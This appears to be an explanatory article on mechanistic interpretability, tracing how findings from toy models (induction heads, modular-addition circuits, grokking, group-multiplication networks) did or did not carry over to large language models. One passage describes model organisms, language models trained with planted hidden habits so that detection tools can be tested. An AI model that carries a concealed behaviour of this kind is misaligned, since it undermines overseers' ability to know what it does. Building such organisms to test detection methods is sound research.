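# How toy models with known ground truth shape what researchers expect of frontier AI systems

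## What a toy model is, and what "known ground truth" means

In research on artificial neural networks, a toy model is a network or task that researchers deliberately make small or artificial so they can study it completely. One such network only adds two numbers on a clock face. Another makes legal moves in the board game Othello, and a third represents a handful of made-up quantities in fewer dimensions than there are quantities. These networks have no practical use. Researchers build them because they can check explanations of each network against the ground truth, which is what they know about it in advance, independently of any analysis.

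Large language models come with very little known ground truth. Their developers choose the training data and procedure, but the procedure sets the parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers can in theory read out every parameter of a trained model and still have no explanation of what the model does.

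Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations in the computations inside the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which traces the history of the term, treats that comparison as the term's first explicit definition. Researchers in the field learned many of their skills and formed many of their expectations about frontier models (the most capable AI models of the time) by studying toy models. Such an expectation is sound only if the finding behind it also holds in the large model.

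### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. Every token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

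*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Here *h″* is what the next layer receives. MLP stands for "multi-layer perceptron", an old name for a simple kind of network. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a very small transformer that computes, at each position in a string of letters, what share of the letters so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold the variables of the calculation. An MLP layer, which works on each token separately, sets the first variable to 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages that variable over the current and earlier positions and writes the result into the second variable. For the input "x, a, c, x", the second variable is one half at the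 last position.

In trained transformers too, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs transform it in place. Elhage and colleagues found an example of attention heads doing this in single-layer networks. The name "Ralph" is usually one token, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where no space comes before it. Some heads attend from the "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

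An MLP consists of neurons, hidden units that each respond more or less strongly to what is in the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing this neuron's value by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron would be easy to interpret, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

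### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

Because single neurons are often hard to interpret, researchers more often speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in one neuron or across many. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activity must both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour that involves it.

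A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated in parallel.

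The researchers tested this account with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activity. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as it should if the state is a real intermediate step.

A probe is a weaker tool, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity, such as whether a given square of an Othello board is empty, black or white. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so careful studies follow a probe with an intervention. Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "self-repair", in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. An intervention that has no effect is therefore poor evidence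 that the part was unused.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can check these explanations of a commercial model only by running further experiments on the same model, because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with.

### Three senses of ground truth

Toy models come with known answers, but to different questions. The phrase "known ground truth" covers at least three situations, which are easy to confuse.

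In many toy models, researchers know the rules of the task. Modular addition, for example, wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. A one-line formula gives the correct output for every pair of inputs. The rules of Othello are longer but just as exact, and a short program can work out the position on the board from the list of moves. The rules don't determine how a network trained on the task arrives at its answers.

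This gap matters because several algorithms can give the same answers, so knowing the rules of a task doesn't tell us which one a network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks generally placed the numbers around a circle. Some then added the two angles, as on a clock face. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out the answer from the slice of the circle it fell in. Modest changes to a network's design determined which method it learned.

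Even the number of algorithms depends on the level of detail at which networks are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a way to recover a number from its remainders), and differ only in low-level detail. So researchers who know the task perfectly may still disagree about what the network does and what would count as doing the same thing.

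In other toys, researchers know the features in the data because they made the data up. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. They could not use real text, because nobody has a list of its true features. Instead, they generated lists of numbers, each zero most of the time and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and treated each number as a feature. They therefore knew how many features there were, how often each occurred and how much each mattered to the network's score, but they had to run the experiment to learn how the network would arrange them. The set-up also assumes that real data consist of features of this sort, which no result from the toy can confirm. The researchers called it "very unclear" what generalises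 to real networks.

In the strongest sense of "known ground truth", someone knows the mechanism itself because they wrote it. The letter-counting network above is of this type. The compiler Tracr takes a program in a simple language and calculates weights for a transformer that will execute it, without any training. Each step of the program becomes its own attention or MLP block, and each variable gets a part of the residual stream that nothing else uses. Researchers can then run an interpretability method on the network and compare the method's output with the program line by line.

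*InterpBench* (2024) points out that such networks look quite unlike those produced by ordinary training, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. As a compromise, it offers a set of networks trained to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinarily trained networks.

Model organisms are usually grouped with toy models, though they fit the description less well. A model organism is a language model trained to have a known behaviour or goal, so that others can test whether their methods find it. The model need not be small, and only the planted behaviour is artificial. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark whose models follow a hidden decision tree, provides what it calls "exact behavioral ground truth". The word "behavioral" is accurate, because the builders know what the model will do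 but not how training made it do so.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give good evidence that the difference matters in practice. They planted harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the talk turns to the military, in language models of about a billion parameters. They used up to seven training methods per habit and adjusted the training so that the models showed the habit about equally often. Tools that read the models' internal activity still detected the habit far more easily in some versions than in others. Training can also damage other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published model organisms had lost much of their general ability to hold a conversation, which makes them doubtful stand-ins for a working model. What researchers know about a model organism's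 internals is closer to what they know about the clock-face network than to what they know about a compiled program.

### Four kinds of lesson

Researchers can learn several things from a toy model, and some may carry over to large models even if others don't. The most specific is a mechanism, or how a network does a particular job. One example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. A mechanism carries over if a large model does the same job in the same way.

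The form of a representation is a looser lesson to take from a toy model than a mechanism is. Small networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as points on a circle. A large model might do the same but use the circle for a different calculation. The representation would then carry over without the mechanism.

Some toy models show the order in which abilities develop during training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. They analysed a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found three phases of training: memorisation, the gradual formation of a circuit, and a clean-up that removed the memorised answers. The sudden rise in accuracy therefore had a gradual cause. This transformer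 used trigonometry to add, but sudden gains in much larger training runs could have similar causes even if those models add numbers differently.

Toy models also let researchers test their methods for analyzing networks. If a method recovers the program that someone compiled into a network, that gives some confidence in the method, though how much is debatable. The method may have succeeded only because the toy was easy, with tidy weights and each variable stored separately. A failure seems more worrying, but it may also be due to the oddity of the test network.

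Researchers have no agreed way to predict which of these lessons will hold up at scale. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when a claim about the mechanism in one model should apply to another. Without such a theory, researchers have to check each case. The eight cases below therefore each need a verdict on all four counts: the mechanism, the representation, the pattern of learning and the confidence in the method.

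### Why the field started small

From the beginning, Elhage and colleagues hoped to find simple patterns and frameworks that researchers could later apply to larger models. In their 2021 paper, they explained that starting with the simplest possible models and working upwards had proved most fruitful because modern language models were so large and complex. Their own networks had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3, their point of comparison, had 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP.

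The second simplification, leaving out MLPs, was partly necessary because the researchers had made much less progress in understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so the researchers estimated that an attention-only approach could explain less than a third of a large model's parameters.

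Even small networks were hard to understand in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table that describes how one head in a one-layer network affects the output has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared understanding such a network to understanding a large database, where one can know how it works but can't take in everything it contains. They could still explain behavior that would have been puzzling from outside. For instance, a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because of the way it stores the three words.

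Others who chose small systems gave similar reasons and were similarly careful. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), who introduced the Othello network in *Emergent World Representations*, hoped that ideas from a simplified setting might eventually be useful for natural language. Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* recommends starting small but says it was not yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models. Elhage and colleagues were more confident about induction heads. They reported that large models also contain many of them, built in the same basic way as in the two-layer models they had studied.

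## Induction heads, from two-layer transformers to large ones

The induction head is probably the best-known finding from a toy model. Elhage and colleagues identified it in a two-layer transformer in December 2021. Less than three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, such as a few worked examples of a task, without a change to its parameters.

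The claim that large models contain heads which copy in this way has held up well, but the claim that these heads explain most in-context learning was too strong.

### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues began by rewriting the attention head as two separate operations. Let *x*ᵢ be the vector of the current token and *x*ⱼ the vector of a token at or before it. The head first gives each *x*ⱼ a score:

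score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢ · *M* *x*ⱼ

It converts the scores into weights *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and then adds this to the current token's residual stream:

sum over *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ *C* *x*ⱼ

The matrix *M*, called the query-key (QK) circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The matrix *C*, called the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions. This split lets researchers work out what a very small transformer can and can't do.

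A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A transformer with one layer of attention can use earlier tokens to predict the next one, but only in a limited way. A head's attention score depends on the current token and the earlier token, and what the head copies depends on the earlier token alone. Each head therefore amounts to a large table of three-token rules, called skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a third token more likely to come next. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", "nes" becomes more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Most of the rules make the earlier token itself more likely to appear again. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly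 did this.

### Why induction takes two layers

Suppose a story introduces a character with an invented name, first name A and surname B, and later mentions A again. The obvious next token is B. To predict it by copying, a head at the second A has to attend to B *because A came before it*. A head in a one-layer model can't do this, because its score for B depends only on the tokens A and B and would be the same whatever word came before B. Training might have produced a rule that B plausibly follows A for a familiar name, but not for an invented one.

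A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at B attends one position back and adds a mark to B's residual stream, meaning "preceded by A". In the second layer, the induction head at the second A compares the current token with these marks instead of with the earlier tokens themselves. In effect its score becomes

score(*i*, *j*) = token *i* · *M* token *j*−1

where *M* gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. The best match is at B. The head attends there, and its copying matrix makes B more likely as the next token. If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

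The rule works for any A and B, so Elhage and colleagues could test it on text where ordinary statistics are useless. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head in the model, both the matching and the copying matrix did. They did not regard the eigenvalue test as conclusive, but together the two tests make a strong case for their explanation of how this one small model's weights produce the behaviour.

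### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and a larger series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't read the mechanism off the weights of models with MLPs, so they redefined an induction head by its behavior, as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict it. Calling a head in a large model an induction head therefore doesn't specify its mechanism.

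Language models generally predict tokens better later in a text, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much the loss falls between the 50th token and the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better.

In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, had a visible bump. The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing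 "The Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always come before "Dursley".

Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers intervened in two ways. They first changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token into what it matches against, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models then showed a rise in in-context learning that they hadn't shown before, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

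The second intervention was ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring the damage. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as they measured it, came from induction heads. But they had no ablations for the larger series, because the cost of a full set grows faster than the size of the model. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

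| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models also included examples from a 13-billion-parameter model, in which some heads that passed the copying test did more than copy. When a text repeated a passage in translation, one head attended to the matching word in the other language. Another, given a list of word pairs with category labels, put about 65% of its attention on earlier pairs of the same category, such as "April fish" for "January bird". These examples show that such heads can do abstract matching, but not how much of in-context learning they account for.

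The rest of the argument was extrapolation. The measurements looked alike in small and large models, and a change in mechanism with size would be expected to show up in them. The researchers advised caution here. The alternative they found most compelling was that large models have room for other kinds of cooperating heads, which might form at the same time as induction heads and together matter more. They also noted that their evidence was better for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, a reservation that turned out to be more important than the first.

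### Copying in larger models

Later ablations support the narrower claim that larger models copy with induction heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examined three models of about a billion active parameters, with different training data and code. Removing three or four heads from each model badly damaged its completion of repeated sequences. Removing random heads from the same layers did no harm in two of the models, but the contrast was weaker in the third. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

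Some models have a lot of spare capacity for copying. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), switching off a model's five strongest induction heads never eliminated its ability to copy. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit a model gets from repetition, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. GPT-2 large has 720 heads, so five may be too few to matter if others can do the same job.

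The internal mechanism can vary as well. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The heads pass different information than in the two-layer toy model, but the resulting behaviour is the same, so the two mechanisms can't be distinguished by tests on repeated tokens.

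### Learning from examples

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, than to a falling loss. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model saw four-letter strings labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. After ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new strings correctly. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%.

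This looked like the causal evidence for large models that Olsson and colleagues had lacked. But a rival explanation was already available. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had described heads that carry a compact code for the task itself. To find them, researchers first record a head's average output on prompts for one task, such as naming the capitals of countries. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer teaches the task, and put the recorded output back in. The head's score is the probability it restores:

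score = P(correct answer, shuffled prompt with the recorded output) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. In GPT-J, these heads attended to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads do, but several of them failed the induction test on random tokens.

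Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many of the heads with the highest induction scores will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

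To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only models of that size would have had little reason to doubt the original claim.

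The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt that score more than removing function-vector heads did. Their finding was sound for that measure, but the measure doesn't track few-shot learning. Their own results had included a clue, since few-shot ability grows with model size, yet they found the same value of about 0.4 in tiny models and in their largest one, which they called strange.

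Crosbie and Shutova's result still holds in part. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations had accidentally removed function-vector heads too, but they didn't test Crosbie and Shutova's models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. The type of task may also matter. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt, so a head can supply the answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. When Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only this pattern of attention, accuracy still fell to 65.3%. Copying can also solve ordered recall, and Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing induction heads hurt performance on that task more than removing random heads did. Copying isn't enough to name the capital of Egypt after examples about Greece and China, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

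Size doesn't determine how much a model depends on each kind of head either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in three models of equal depth, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning. But the two models that reused layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same block twice, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

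The function-vector account may need revision. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate heads push towards the correct answer and others push against it. Removing the heads that push against it from models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case the two groups almost cancelled out, so removing both would have suggested that neither had any effect.

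### Does copying have to come first?

The two kinds of head also appear at different times. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculated that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads would retain some of their importance for few-shot learning.

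Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by making copying less useful during training. They trained two models of a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they ignored errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. This model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the induction test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the abrupt jump did not occur. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

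Few-shot learning developed anyway. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that no example contained the right answer, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered. The accuracies are low, the main comparison rests on one training run per model, and some copying remained, so a weak form of the stepping-stone idea could still be true. But few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden transition that Olsson and colleagues observed. That transition marks when the model learns to copy. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the loss measure on tokens that copying can't predict, the jump disappeared even in the ordinary model.

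### Which claims carried over

Large models have copying heads too, and these also appear suddenly during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models than in the toy but based on the same core principle, which is consistent with the ablation results. The evidence on representation is more limited. The translation head suggests that large models can match by meaning as well as by exact token, but Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace how it does so.

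The claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning was right for small attention-only models and for one way of measuring it, but it fails for few-shot learning in models above about a billion parameters. Ablation was a useful method throughout, and the mistakes came from treating two measures as one and from removing heads that had more than one role. The largest model in any of these experiments has 20 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in frontier models. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still introduces induction heads with the argument that they are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, and cites Crosbie and Shutova as corroboration.

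## Modular addition, one task with several learned algorithms

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained an entire trained network, a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Their result encouraged researchers to expect that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar algorithms, so that an explanation of a small network would also apply to larger ones. It also encouraged them to expect grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, in larger models. Later work on small networks found several algorithms where there had seemed to be one, and studies of language models have found only a milder and less consistent delay in accuracy on unseen examples.

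### The task and the delay

Nanda and colleagues studied addition on a clock face with *p* = 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The network receives three tokens, the numbers *a* and *b* and an equals sign, and has to output the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing.

The network memorised the training questions early, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions). Power and colleagues first reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several artificial tasks. The improvement was puzzling because a network that already gets every training question right seems to have nothing left to learn.

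### How the network adds

The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. It represents *a* by the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and does the same for *b*. The frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit. With *k* = 1 they are next to each other, and with *k* = 2 they are twice as far apart around the circle.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

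cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The results are the coordinates of the point for *a* + *b*. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the circle takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

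Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then a multiple of *p*.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With *k* = 1 alone, 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 still score 0.62. The other frequencies have near misses too, but in different places:

| Frequency | *c* = 2 (right) | *c* = 1 or 3 | *c* = 0 or 4 | *c* = 5 or 6 |
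|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores high at one frequency and low at the other two. The network adds these scores, which gives the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

A larger *p* makes a single frequency much less useful. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error in the weights could change the network's choice. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

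There are 56 frequencies for *p* = 113, but a network needs only a few. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that if the frequencies are random, the number required for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of *p*. Networks can also solve the task with one frequency, but this gives poor margins, and the researchers rarely saw networks do it.

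### The evidence, and what happens during training

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the network's weights. The table that turns numbers into vectors had sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

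When the researchers then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss became much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the formula leaves out were, if anything, increasing it. When the researchers blocked the ten directions in MLP activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

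Because they knew which frequencies mattered, they could also follow the circuit as it formed. Their *restricted loss* keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. Their *excluded loss* leaves those frequencies out and applies to the training questions, so it is low while the network can answer from memory. The two measures changed at different times:

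| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long middle phase, the network gradually switched from memorisation to the circuit, but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed this. The researchers attribute both the switch and the clean-up to weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero during training. The circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours it.

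Their other experiments fit this explanation. With weaker weight decay, grokking took longer, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation, it didn't happen. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

Researchers hoped that similar measures could give warning of sudden changes in large models. But the restricted and excluded losses depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues had found by analysing the network after training. They acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and that their measures were specific to small networks on this one task.

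### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found much the same algorithm when they varied the prime, the number of layers and the amount of data. Zhong and colleagues varied something else, the strength of attention, and so obtained both the angle-adding method, which they call the "clock", and the midpoint method, the "pizza". For one frequency, the two give these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

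pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score comes from the midpoint, which gets closer to the centre of the circle as the two numbers move apart. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 have the answer 2, and the clock gives 2 a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, where the neighbouring answers score 0.14. The method fails if the two numbers are exactly opposite, because the midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

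This weakness let the researchers tell the algorithms apart. They isolated one circle in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and it got none right for certain differences between *a* and *b*. With all six circles, it answered every question correctly, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

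Which algorithm a network learns depends on what it can easily compute. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that taking a midpoint only requires adding vectors, while adding angles requires multiplying their coordinates. Attention can do this multiplication because its weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of learned and uniform attention and saw a sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

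Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular representations, and the figure was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some networks placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test for circles was strict, and a network could fail it just because one of its main directions mixed two frequencies. Even so, later accounts of the result tend to omit these exceptions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, and lists Zhong and colleagues' study among them.

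### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 ways to reorder five objects also form a group, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on which comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used mathematical groups to test whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. They argued that if networks do, insights from small models will transfer to the most advanced ones. If networks don't, they wrote, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but should shift their effort to automated methods that work directly on large models.

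They proposed a single algorithm for every group. The network represents each element *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and scores each candidate *c* by

trace(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock score.

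In a network trained on reorderings of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output, and the loss fell when Chughtai and colleagues discarded the rest. Other networks used different sets and learned them in a different order. The researchers concluded that the general algorithm was universal but its details were not, so studying one network wouldn't be enough to understand the others.

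In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks stored these matrices or multiplied them. Instead, neurons tested simple facts about the answer, such as whether the combined reordering sends item 1 to position 5. The reorderings that share such a fact form a coset. Each such neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to each of the two inputs, and the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the fact is true. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

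They found this pattern in more than 99% of neurons across 228 networks. The pattern also suggests that the networks should improve if their neurons replace negative values with positive ones of the same size. The original neurons replace them with zero, which loses information if all that matters is whether the sum is zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

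They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. If a network counts how many cosets the true answer and a candidate share, its scores will correlate with the trace even though it never multiplies matrices. Ablations don't distinguish the two accounts either, because the same weights are important in both.

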